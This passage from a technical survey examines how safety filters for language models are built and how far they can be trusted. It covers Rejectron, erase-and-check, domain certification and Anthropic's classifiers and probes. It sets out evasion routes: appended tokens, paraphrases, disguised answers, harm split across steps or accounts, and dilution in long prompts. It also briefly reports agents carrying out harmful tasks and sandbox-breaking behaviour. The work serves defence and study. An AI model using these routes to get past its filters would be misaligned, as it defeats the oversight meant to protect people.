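2. Look for another rule c in C that agrees with h on every training prompt but disagrees with it on as many test prompts as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the test prompts, decline on every prompt where they differ. Then go back to step 2 with the test prompts that remain.
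4. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything that is left.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the test prompts, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Ordinary training can do step 2 with an artificial dataset. This dataset contains every training prompt n + 1 times with the label that h gives it, and every remaining test prompt once with the opposite of h's label. The rule with the fewest errors on this dataset is the one that step 2 needs, because a single disagreement with h on a training prompt adds more errors than all the test prompts together can.

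When the algorithm stops, every rule that fits the training data disagrees with h on at most a fraction ε of the test prompts. The true rule f fits the training data, so h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of those prompts. This holds however the attacker chose them.

Refusals are also limited, because the algorithm never declines a training prompt. The set S depends on at most 1/ε + 1 rules from C, and a small d limits the number of possible sets, so it is unlikely that any of them would contain all n training prompts and still exclude many new prompts from the same distribution.

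### How many prompts it takes

If the operator allows errors on a share ε of the test batch, then with probability 1 − δ the share of new prompts from P that the filter refuses is at most

(1/n) · [(2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)].

With d = 100, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 1%, this gives:

| Errors allowed in the test batch | Bound on refusals of ordinary prompts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1% |
| 6.5% | 6.5% |
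| 1% | 42% |

The bounds are weaker for future prompts from the same Q, at 22% for errors and 11% for refusals. For both rates to be at most 1% within the batch, the learner would need about 53 million labelled prompts and as many test prompts.

Apart from the logarithm and constants, the balanced bound is √(d/n), or 1% in this example. Ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, has a rate of about d/n, or 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on the √(d/n) rate, even with unlimited unlabelled prompts from Q.

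To see where the square root comes from, suppose ordinary traffic includes 10,000 rare prompts, each with a probability of one in a million, and that 100 of them are harmful in no recognisable pattern. The attacker draws evenly from the 10,000. About 37% of these prompts will not appear among a million training prompts. If the filter lets the unseen ones through, about 0.37% of the attacker's prompts are misses. If it declines them, it refuses about 0.37% of ordinary traffic. If it declines only some of them, the miss and refusal rates still add up to about 0.37%. In general, the attacker does best with √(dn) rare prompts, and the sum of the two rates is then proportional to √(d/n).

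The VC dimension of a neural network, d, is typically at least on the order of its number of parameters. With d = 12 billion, the size of Llama Guard 4, and a million training prompts, the bound on each rate is about 700, which is uninformative because a rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 10% would take about 110 trillion labelled prompts, which a service receiving a million prompts a day would need about 300,000 years to collect.

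A linear probe that reads 5,000 activations would need only about 26 million labelled prompts for the same 10%, but a linear rule on those activations would have to separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. Neural networks generalise far better in practice than their VC dimension suggests, so a large filter trained with Rejectron might still work well. But most of the evidence for this comes from test data that resemble the training data, and here the attacker picks the test data.

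### When the labels are wrong

Suppose even the best rule in C gets a share u of the labels wrong, both in training and in use. Goldwasser and colleagues show that nobody can then guarantee that both the error rate and the refusal rate are below √(u/8). If u is 5%, this bound is about 8%. Labels of this quality are realistic, since the two annotators in the audit of 1,050 exchanges described earlier must have disagreed on at least 58.

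Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the sharpest known upper bound for this case, although only for training data with a convenient mathematical form. The bound uses a reference rule, the one with the smallest total of training and test errors. The error rate under Q is at most the reference rule's test error, plus a penalty, plus an arbitrarily small ε. The penalty is the sum of the reference rule's training error and the lowest training error of any rule, divided by the limit on refusals. If each of these three errors is 0.1%, the bound is about 20% when the filter may refuse 1% of ordinary prompts and about 4% when it may refuse 5%, so even a few wrong labels can raise the bound substantially when the limit on refusals is tight.

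### Refusing prompts from new users

PQ learning limits refusals only for prompts from P. No absolute limit could hold for Q, because if Q consists entirely of attacks, refusing all of it may be the right decision. Goldwasser and colleagues instead give the additive bound that appeared earlier for harm, with TV again the total variation distance:

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q).

Suppose a hospital joins the service and its staff write prompts unlike any in the training data. The distance is then 1, so the filter may reject everything they send. Without labels for the new prompts, the filter cannot distinguish them from an attacker's.

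The density-ratio bound also limits how often the filter refuses prompts from a new customer whose prompts overlap with ordinary traffic. If the filter refuses 6.5% of ordinary prompts, it could refuse up to 65% of prompts from the earlier customer who asked about chemistry ten times as often as others.

### Seeing the prompts before answering them

Rejectron can handle repeated errors because it processes the test prompts as a batch before selecting which to decline. It can easily miss a single copy of a prompt that h misclassifies, but if thousands of copies arrive, any rule that fits the training data and labels that prompt differently will disagree with h on a large share of the batch.

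In the handwritten-letter experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. A random forest was wrong on 3.6% of new images and a small neural network on 1.3%. For the attack, they made 3,000 copies of one misclassified image of each letter, changing one pixel very slightly in each copy. They mixed these 24,000 copies with 24,000 ordinary images.

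SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to decline without seeing the test images, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on the attack. SelectiveNet declined 24% of the images, so the second figure is higher than an even mix should allow and may come from a different mix. In another test, where half of the images were capital letters, which weren't in the training data, its error rate was only 0.81%.

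Goldwasser and colleagues' own method was a single round of an unsupervised variant of Rejectron, which trains one classifier to tell training images from test images and declines to classify images that clearly belong to the test set. On the curves they report, a suitable threshold gives both few errors on the test images and few refusals of ordinary letters. This is encouraging, but classifying eight letters is much easier than filtering harmful prompts.

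A chatbot has to answer within seconds, so it can't wait for a large batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an operator could check a day's images afterwards and remove offensive ones, but an operator can't take back dangerous instructions that a user has already read. The operator could also apply the set S from yesterday's batch to today's prompts. The guarantee then covers new prompts from yesterday's Q, but the attacker can choose a different Q today.

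The bound on errors is also an average over the whole batch. If attackers send 1% of the prompts and the bound on errors is 6.5%, all their prompts could get through without violating the guarantee. The operator would need a bound well below 1%, but at 1% the bound on refusals is already 42% in the example above. Putting each user's prompts in a separate batch would solve this, but each batch would need on the order of d/ε² prompts, and few users send that many.

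### How this fits with the impossibility theorem

Rejectron's guarantee holds against attackers with unlimited computing power, but in the time-lock theorem, an attacker with modest computing power gets past every fast filter. Both results are correct, and they are consistent because the time-lock construction violates one of Rejectron's premises.

In that construction, a prompt is harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle that unlocks a request on the model's list. The VC dimension doesn't prevent Rejectron from handling this label, because it depends on the ways a class can label inputs, not on how long the labels take to compute. A class that contains only f has d = 0 even if f takes a trillion steps. But if C contains f, the rules that Rejectron picks from C may be as slow as f, and the resulting filter may be as slow as the model, in which case the time-lock theorem doesn't cover it.

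If C contains only fast rules, it doesn't contain f, and the guarantee no longer applies. The version of the guarantee for imperfect rules is also useless here, because its bound depends on the best rule's errors. A fast rule blocks the attacker's prompts about as often as harmless ones, so its error rates on the two kinds of prompt add up to almost 1, and at least one of them must be close to one half or higher.

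If the attacker makes a new puzzle for each prompt, a fast filter gains little from seeing a small batch of prompts together. Its advantage on m prompts is at most about m times its advantage on one. Very large batches might still help, because the theorem's limit on the advantage for one prompt is small but not negligible.

Even without puzzles, Rejectron needs an efficient way to find the rule with the fewest errors. Goldwasser and colleagues assume one exists, but for many classes of rules nobody knows of one.

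### What PQ learning costs to compute

Finding the rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard even for very simple classes of rules. Kalai and Kanade showed that a weaker requirement, called reliable learning, is enough for PQ learning. A reliable learner must make almost no mistakes of one kind, such as flagging harmless prompts, and about as few of the other kind as the best rule that never makes the first kind.

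The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first trains a classifier. From the prompts that this classifier classifies as harmless, it then builds a mixture of training prompts, which keep their true labels, and test prompts, which are all labelled harmful. A reliable learner trained on this mixture finds a rule that flags many test prompts but hardly any harmless training prompts. The algorithm declines whatever the rule flags, and repeats the process. It then does the same with the prompts classified as harmful. An operator worried only about misses could skip this last step, because every miss is a prompt that the filter classified as harmless.

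Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any PQ learner yields a reliable learner, so the two require about the same amount of computation. PQ learning is easy for the parity functions described earlier, because the filter can solve linear equations and decline any prompt whose label doesn't follow from the training labels.

Conjunctions are probably harder, though they look simpler. In a conjunction, a prompt is harmful exactly when it contains every warning sign on some unknown list. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions could also be used to learn DNF formulas efficiently, which researchers have tried to do since 1984 without success. DNF formulas are lists of alternative conjunctions, such as "A and B, or C and not D". A harm policy that prohibits several combinations is naturally a DNF formula.

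### Refusing a whole batch

A learner might have an easier task if it could refuse an entire test set. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) proposed such a model in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. The learner either rejects the test set or accepts it and returns a classifier, which must have a low error rate on the test distribution. If the test and training distributions are the same, the learner must accept with high probability.

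One of their methods calculates the average of every product of up to k features in the training data and in the test data. It rejects the test batch if any average differs noticeably between the two, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training data. With 1,000 yes-or-no features and k = 4, there are more than 40 billion products. The method works for linear rules, decision trees and some other classes if the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

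Other classes of labels take too long to learn in this model. One is the class of monotone labels, for which adding a warning sign never turns a harmful prompt into a harmless one. This seems a natural assumption about harm. With k features, ordinary learning of monotone labels takes time that grows roughly as 2 to the power √k, while any learner in this model needs time exponential in k. For 100 features, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps for ordinary learning and about 10³⁰ in this model.

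This learning model would also be inconvenient for a chatbot. The learner is allowed to reject whenever the two distributions differ at all, so a few attackers could get the whole batch rejected, including other users' prompts. Some later versions require the learner to accept if the distributions are close.

In general, rejecting whole batches is no easier than rejecting single prompts. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed how to convert any batch-rejecting learner that works for every training distribution into a PQ learner, which can reject single prompts. When the original learner rejects, it has distinguished a batch of m test prompts from a batch of m training prompts. If we replace the training prompts with test prompts one at a time, the probability of rejection must rise by an amount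 of order 1/m in at least one of the m steps. That step gives a weak test for a single prompt, with an advantage of the same order.

The algorithm combines many weak tests to divide the prompts into regions. The filter declines in regions where nearly all prompts come from the test set. In every other region, either the prompts come almost entirely from the training set, or the original learner accepts and provides a classifier. The conversion takes polynomially many steps, so known obstacles to PQ learning also apply to batches. Even for linear rules, an efficient learner that works for every training distribution would solve the DNF problem.

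The same paper shows that linear rules become easy to PQ-learn if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. An operator can do something similar by writing prompts and checking the model's answers. But the algorithm chooses points in a mathematical space, and if that space consists of activations, there may be no prompt that produces a given point.

Assumptions about the training data also help. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient PQ learners for several classes under such assumptions, and its results hold even when an adversary chooses the test set. Chandrasekaran and colleagues have since reduced the running time for DNF formulas with s terms from roughly k^√s to k^(log² s), where k is the number of features. Their algorithm requires training prompts in which every combination of features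 is equally likely. Natural language isn't distributed this way, so these algorithms don't yet give an operator a guarantee for real prompts.

### Certificates for additions to a known prompt

A certificate is a proof that a filter's decision holds for every prompt in a stated set. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, certify decisions about harmful prompts to which an attacker has added extra tokens. Their certificates need no assumptions about P, Q or the VC dimension.

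Their procedure, erase-and-check, can use any filter. If the attacker may add up to ℓ tokens to the end of a prompt, the procedure checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to ℓ. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

To prove the guarantee, let x be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and suppose the attacker sends x followed by j extra tokens, where j is at most ℓ. When the procedure removes the last j tokens, x remains. The filter flags x, so the procedure blocks the attacker's prompt. The content of the extra tokens doesn't matter, nor does the attacker's computing power or knowledge of the filter.

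The same argument works for tokens added elsewhere, but the procedure then has to check many more versions. For up to 20 added tokens and a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Erase-and-check therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful prompts under attack as the filter catches without an attack. The filter's share without an attack can be measured without running any attacks. On a public set of harmful requests, it was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

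No certificate bounds the rate of false refusals, which tends to rise with the number of checks because a single flag blocks a prompt. Removing the end of a harmless question can make it look dangerous, for example when "How do I kill a Python process?" loses its last words. If each check wrongly flagged a harmless text with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, 21 checks would refuse about 2% of harmless prompts and 1,800 checks about 84%. Real checks are far from independent because the versions of the prompt they examine are so similar. With up to 20 tokens removed from the end, Kumar and colleagues measured false refusal rates of 3% for Llama 2 and 2% for DistilBERT, which they had trained on shortened harmless prompts to keep this rate low.

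They also tested faster variants without the certificate. One checks a random 30% of the versions and still caught more than 90% of the attack prompts in their test. Because the original request is among the checked versions only about 30% of the time, this variant must mostly rely on the filter also flagging versions that are close to the original. An attacker who knew this could look for additions that make those versions pass.

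### What these certificates leave out

The certificate covers only additions to prompts that the filter already flags. Llama 2 flags 92% of the harmful requests in the test set, so the certificate doesn't cover the other 8%, and an attacker can choose one of those and send it unchanged. The 92% is an average over the test set, so it doesn't bound residual harm when the attacker chooses the request. DistilBERT's 100% doesn't provide a bound either, because it applies only to the requests in that set.

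The certificate doesn't cover paraphrases either. Erasing tokens can recover the original prompt only if all of its tokens are still there in the same order. If the attacker replaces even one word with a synonym, erasing the synonym leaves a gap, and the filter may or may not flag the result. Increasing ℓ doesn't restore the missing word. The certificate also doesn't cover new requests that resemble nothing the filter has learned to flag, or prompts that hide a request in a puzzle, because erasing tokens from them may never produce text the filter flags. If the puzzle is hidden in an innocent question about gardening, for example, erasing parts of the question only produces shorter innocent text.

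To certify a larger set, such as all prompts with the same meaning as a known harmful one, the procedure would need a way to get from any paraphrase back to a version that the filter flags, but nobody can list all the paraphrases of a sentence the way one can list its shortened versions.

### Bounding the answer for every prompt

Domain certification avoids the problem of describing the attacker's prompts by putting the bound on the answers. It suits assistants with a narrow task, such as answering questions about tax. The operator trains a small language model B on text from that domain, and B never sees the user's prompt. When the large model M writes an answer y to a prompt x, the system releases it only if

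M(y | x) ≤ c·B(y)

for some fixed number c, and otherwise refuses.

The system releases a given answer y with probability M(y | x) or not at all, so this probability is at most c·B(y) for every prompt. Adding up over a set H of forbidden answers gives

Pr[the user gets an answer in H] ≤ c·B(H).

The attacker controls x, but x doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound. If B gives the forbidden answers a total probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and c is 10¹⁰, then no prompt has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing a forbidden answer on each attempt.

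Choosing c is difficult because a good answer is far more likely under M, which is given the question, than under B, which isn't. If M gives a particular good answer a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and B gives it 10⁻⁴⁰, the system can release it only if c is at least 10²⁰. For the bound to be useful, forbidden answers must then be even rarer under B. This may be realistic for a tax assistant that must not give out recipes for explosives, but it can't work for a general chatbot that has to discuss chemistry.

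The bound also requires a set H that doesn't depend on the prompt, but some answers, such as "Yes, that will work", are dangerous only after a few questions. B will give that answer a fairly high probability. Domain certification also filters answers, so an operator who can only block prompts can't use it.

### The guarantees side by side

| Guarantee | What the attacker may do | What it assumes | What it bounds | What it costs |
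|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQ learning with Rejectron | Choose every test prompt, knowing the filter | Correct labels from a known class of VC dimension d; the filter sees the batch before answering | Errors in the batch and refusals of ordinary prompts, each at about √(d/n) apart from a logarithm | Up to 1/ε extra training runs; of the order of d/ε² labelled prompts and as many test prompts |
| Learning that may reject the whole batch | Choose any test distribution | Correct labels from a known class; for efficient methods, training data of a convenient form | Errors in any batch that the learner accepts | Honest users lose service when it rejects |
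| Erase-and-check, additions at the end | Add up to ℓ tokens after a harmful prompt | The filter flags the original prompt | Misses, at no more than the filter's rate on the original prompts | ℓ + 1 checks per prompt; more false refusals |
| Erase-and-check, scattered additions | Add up to ℓ tokens anywhere | The filter flags the original prompt | The same | A number of checks that grows exponentially with ℓ |
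| Domain certification | Send any prompt | Forbidden answers are extremely unlikely under a model trained only on the permitted domain | The probability of releasing a forbidden answer, at c·B(H) | A second model; refusal of unusual good answers; a narrow range of topics |

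## Which assumptions deployed safety classifiers meet

Companies choose filters for their cost, speed and test results, without much regard for the assumptions of theorems. The impossibility theorems assume that a filter is much weaker than the model, can't see inside it, or can't recognise a harmful answer. When a real filter breaks one of these assumptions, the defender gains only in that the proof that the filter must fail no longer applies. The guarantees assume a fixed definition of harm or attacks of a known kind, and lose their force when these assumptions fail, which helps the attacker.

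### Anthropic's filters

In the first of Anthropic's two detailed papers about its filters, Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and prohibited content. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each rule. The developers then translate these examples, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the filters on the result. To change what the filters block, they edit the rules and generate new examples.

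Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak against a prototype classifier system, meaning a single technique that gets detailed answers to all ten prohibited questions about weapons. According to Anthropic, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. An improved version refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the model alone and required 23.7% more computation. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then let the public attack a filtered model for a week in February 2025. Of the 339 participants, four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

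In the second paper, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. Paid testers attacked each design, and the researchers counted an attack as a serious weakness if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
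| One exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The first row shows a retrained version of the 2025 design. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the design in the last row without finding a universal jailbreak. Its refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic estimates that this design would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

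Anthropic seems to use similar filters now. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes Claude Opus 5's cybersecurity filter as a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier. OpenAI also filters in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage only detects whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject.

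The newer models depend heavily on their filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer) with the production safeguards switched off. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Anthropic set the released version's cybersecurity filters to a temporarily wider safety margin and says it is working on the resulting false positives.

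### How much less the filter computes

The time-lock theorem covers only filters that run much faster than the model. Sharma and colleagues' prototype filters were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected. Anthropic later switched to classifiers based on its smaller, though not tiny, Haiku models. In the earlier illustration with ε = ½, a filter with 1% of the model's computing time was already well outside the theorem's scope. Anthropic's published overheads range from about 1% to 24%, so by this measure its classifiers don't meet the theorem's assumption, which helps the defender.

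The assumption is closer to the truth if we count only sequential steps, which are what matter for a time-lock puzzle. The 2025 input filter gives its verdict as a single predicted token. The model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and each depends on the ones before it. If it writes 5,000, it takes roughly 5,000 times as many sequential steps as a filter with the same number of layers. Even a filter as large as the model can therefore take too few sequential steps to solve a problem that has to be solved step by step.

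An operator can also use a reasoning model as the filter. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They ran eight kinds of attack against GPT-4o and had o3 and Llama Guard each check both the prompts and the answers. o3 missed at most 4% of attempts for any kind of attack, while Llama Guard missed up to 48%. These figures also include attempts that GPT-4o itself refused. But o3 took about seven seconds per exchange, compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard, and it flagged 14% of harmless prompts, compared with 6%.

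Anthropic also has its models assess their own conversations. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Claude has done this since June 2026, immediately after each reply, on a large part of Anthropic's traffic. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The assessor is as capable as the model, so the theorem's assumption fails. But the assessment comes after the user has the answer, and it doesn't block anything. A prompt that misled the model when it answered may also mislead it during the assessment.

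### Filters that read activations

Ball and colleagues assume that a filter can't see the model's internals, which isn't true of a probe. For each token, Cunningham and colleagues' probe takes a weighted sum of the activations from every layer, using fixed weights, and converts it into a probability of harm. It also averages over neighbouring tokens so one odd word doesn't trigger a block.

Training such a probe is hard because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, because half of its labels are "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then score the opening as harmless without a penalty, but a confident false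 alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange brings a large one.

The probe takes very little computation to run. On Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer would need an estimated 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, nearly matching a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two combined did better than either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. In the final design, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of their scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

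This helps the defender, because a probe can reuse computation the model has already done, but it provides no guarantee of its own. A linear probe can detect harm only if harm changes the activations in a consistent way, and its training examples determine which changes it responds to. Anthropic says that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. The recorded attacks are weak evidence for this, since nobody had adapted them to the probe. The 198,000 attempts against the final design are better evidence, because that design included a probe.

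The learning guarantees don't help much either. A probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 would have about 188,000 weights. With that many weights, Rejectron, the algorithm that may decline to judge a prompt, would need about 1.2 billion labelled prompts to keep both errors and abstentions below 10%. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if some setting of the weights classified every prompt correctly.

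Many operators can't use a probe. A company that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text, and so would an outside regulator without special access. The assumption that the filter has no access to the model's internals still holds for them.

### Answers that a filter cannot read

The impossibility theorem for output filters concerns answers whose harm nobody can quickly detect from the text. In Anthropic's 2025 design, the output filter couldn't see the prompt, and attackers exploited a weaker version of this problem by getting the model to disguise its answers as something harmless. Sharma and colleagues had partly prepared for this by training the input filter to block prompts that try to set up a code.

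An exchange classifier makes most such disguises much less useful, because it also sees the prompt. The information needed to disguise the answer and to understand it is usually in the conversation, where the classifier can use it too. There may be exceptions if the attacker holds a secret that isn't in the conversation, or if the harm depends on later events, as with the business plan that Ball and colleagues describe. An operator could also withhold text that the classifier can't interpret, since few honest users need it.

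In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the exchange classifier had fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as the separate filters. The assumption that harmful answers are unreadable is therefore false for most of them, which helps the defender.

Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions in a difficult science test correctly, but only 32.3% with one kind of disguise and 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce the model's ability less.

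An operator who can only block prompts gets little of this benefit, because an exchange classifier has no more information than an input filter until the model starts to answer.

The theorems also assume that a block takes effect. During the test of the 2025 prototype, one participant seemed to have discovered a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the answers, but a software fault had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after each flag.

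### Harm spread over several steps

The harm predicate h(x, y) labels one prompt and one answer, but Anthropic's plan for safeguards against weapons of mass destruction expects attackers to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If every answer in such a series is harmless by itself, the residual harm R(F, D) is zero even without a filter, although the answers together may be dangerous. A filter can therefore meet any bound on R(F, D) and still let the whole series through.

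Agents make the problem more pressing, because they work in many small steps. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, collected 2,653 tasks that divide a harmful goal into steps resembling routine computer work. They gave guard models the written instructions for the first step alone, then for the first two steps, and so on. The guard models flagged these shares of the tasks:

| Guard model | First step | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
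|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 4.11% | 11.61% | 22.04% | 27.03% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 2.30% | 5.28% | 11.46% | 16.59% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 1.36% | 3.58% | 9.52% | 15.30% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.87% | 3.51% | 10.32% | 16.21% |

The agents carried out the tasks much more often than the guard models flagged them. Depending on the model and the agent software, 20% to 90% of runs ended in behaviour that a judge model classified as harmful.

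The three versions of Qwen3Guard did about equally well with all the steps, although the largest has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Feng and colleagues suspect that the problem is the training data rather than the filter's size. If they are right, extra computing power alone won't help, and the theorems about weak filters don't explain the failure.

Part of the gap between the judge and the guard models may also be because the judge received the harmful goal and the agent's actions, while the guard models received only the instructions. When Feng and colleagues ran the tasks with one coding model in three agent programs, the judge labelled between 23% and 34% of the runs harmful after the first step alone. A filter that also checked the agent's actions might therefore do better. The benchmark contains only harmful tasks, so it doesn't measure how many harmless tasks a stricter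 guard model would block. Feng and colleagues didn't test probes or Anthropic's exchange classifiers.

Reading a whole conversation can be enough to catch an attack if the harm eventually becomes visible. Xin and colleagues tested an attack that begins innocently and escalates over several turns. Llama Guard, checking both sides of the conversation, missed only 4% of these attempts against GPT-4o. But reading the whole conversation doesn't help when every step looks routine, or when an attacker spreads the steps over several conversations or accounts that the filter reads separately.

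In principle, an operator could limit how much a series of answers reveals. Let Z be the dangerous knowledge that the user lacks, and let Y₁ to Y_k be the answers they receive. Suppose that each answer, given all the earlier ones, reveals at most b bits of information about Z. Then by the chain rule of information theory,

I(Z; Y₁, …, Y_k) = Σ I(Z; Y_i | Y₁, …, Y_(i−1)) ≤ k·b.

If the user needs 2,000 bits and b is 50, 40 answers could be enough. To keep the total below 200 bits over 1,000 questions, the operator would have to keep each answer below 0.2 bits. That would rule out most useful answers on the subject, including textbook material. It is also unclear how to measure b for real text.

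Anthropic has some ways to look beyond a single exchange. Its plan includes offline classifiers, which search for jailbreaks after a conversation and are more powerful than the classifiers that run during it. These can detect a long project before it is finished, but the user keeps any answers already received.

### A changing definition of harm

Most of the theorems assume that h is fixed, and Rejectron also needs correct labels for it. But companies revise their policies from one model to the next. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it began to allow all users to search for vulnerabilities in source code, which Claude Fable 5 had blocked. Anthropic still blocked the same work on compiled programs, because attackers do it more often than defenders. A filter trained under the old policy would have had the wrong label for every request to search source code for vulnerabilities.

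Even a few outdated labels can weaken a guarantee. Suppose a new policy changes the labels of 1% of the training prompts, and the operator keeps the old labels. The penalty for wrong labels in the bound by Chandrasekaran and colleagues is 1% divided by the limit on refusals. If that limit is 5%, the filter may be wrong on up to 20% of the attacker's prompts, even if some rule in the class fits the new policy perfectly. The constitution makes such mistakes easier to correct because developers can generate new examples from the new rules instead of relabelling old prompts by hand.

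Harm can also depend on who is asking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. The same prompt and answer may therefore be acceptable for one user and prohibited for another. The harm predicate would then be h(x, y, u), where u is the user, and a filter that reads only the text can't compute it.

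This dependence on the user helps the defender, because the operator knows u. The harm floors are high when harmful prompts closely resemble harmless ones that the operator wants to answer. If vetted security researchers can use Mythos, Anthropic can block more cybersecurity prompts on Fable without turning those researchers away. Anthropic says it accepts that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless uses. These blocks mostly affect researchers who haven't been vetted.

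Policy changes also make refusal rates hard to compare. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. A fall in blocks can come from a more accurate classifier or a narrower definition of harm, and the total alone doesn't show which.

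When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers it, either Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. The formula for residual harm treats every blocked prompt as harmless, so it needs a second term here:

R = Pr[x passes and the main model's answer is harmful] + Pr[x is blocked and the older model's answer is harmful].

A filter that blocked every prompt would no longer reduce R to zero, because the older model could still cause harm despite its own safeguards.

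### Attacks unlike the test prompts

Error rates from a test carry over to attackers only if their prompts resemble the test prompts, or at least aren't vastly more common in their traffic than in the test. Kramár and colleagues measured what happens when the prompts change. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tested them on several kinds of prompt. They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a filter:

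| Test prompts | Simple linear probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
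| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt are harmful, they make up only one part in 9,000 of the average, and the probe misses nearly all such attacks. The selected probe computes an average for each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It therefore copes well with long prompts, although Kramár and colleagues had trained it only on short ones. (Training on long prompts as well would have cost 22 times as much.)

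Taking a maximum also gives a long harmless prompt more chances to trigger the filter, as erase-and-check does. One variant, which used the highest single-token score, missed none of the attacks in long prompts and 3.94% of the rewritten attacks, but it flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

Combining the two kinds of filter worked best, with Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying only the prompts that the selected probe was unsure about. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than either filter alone. Such a combination can also have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

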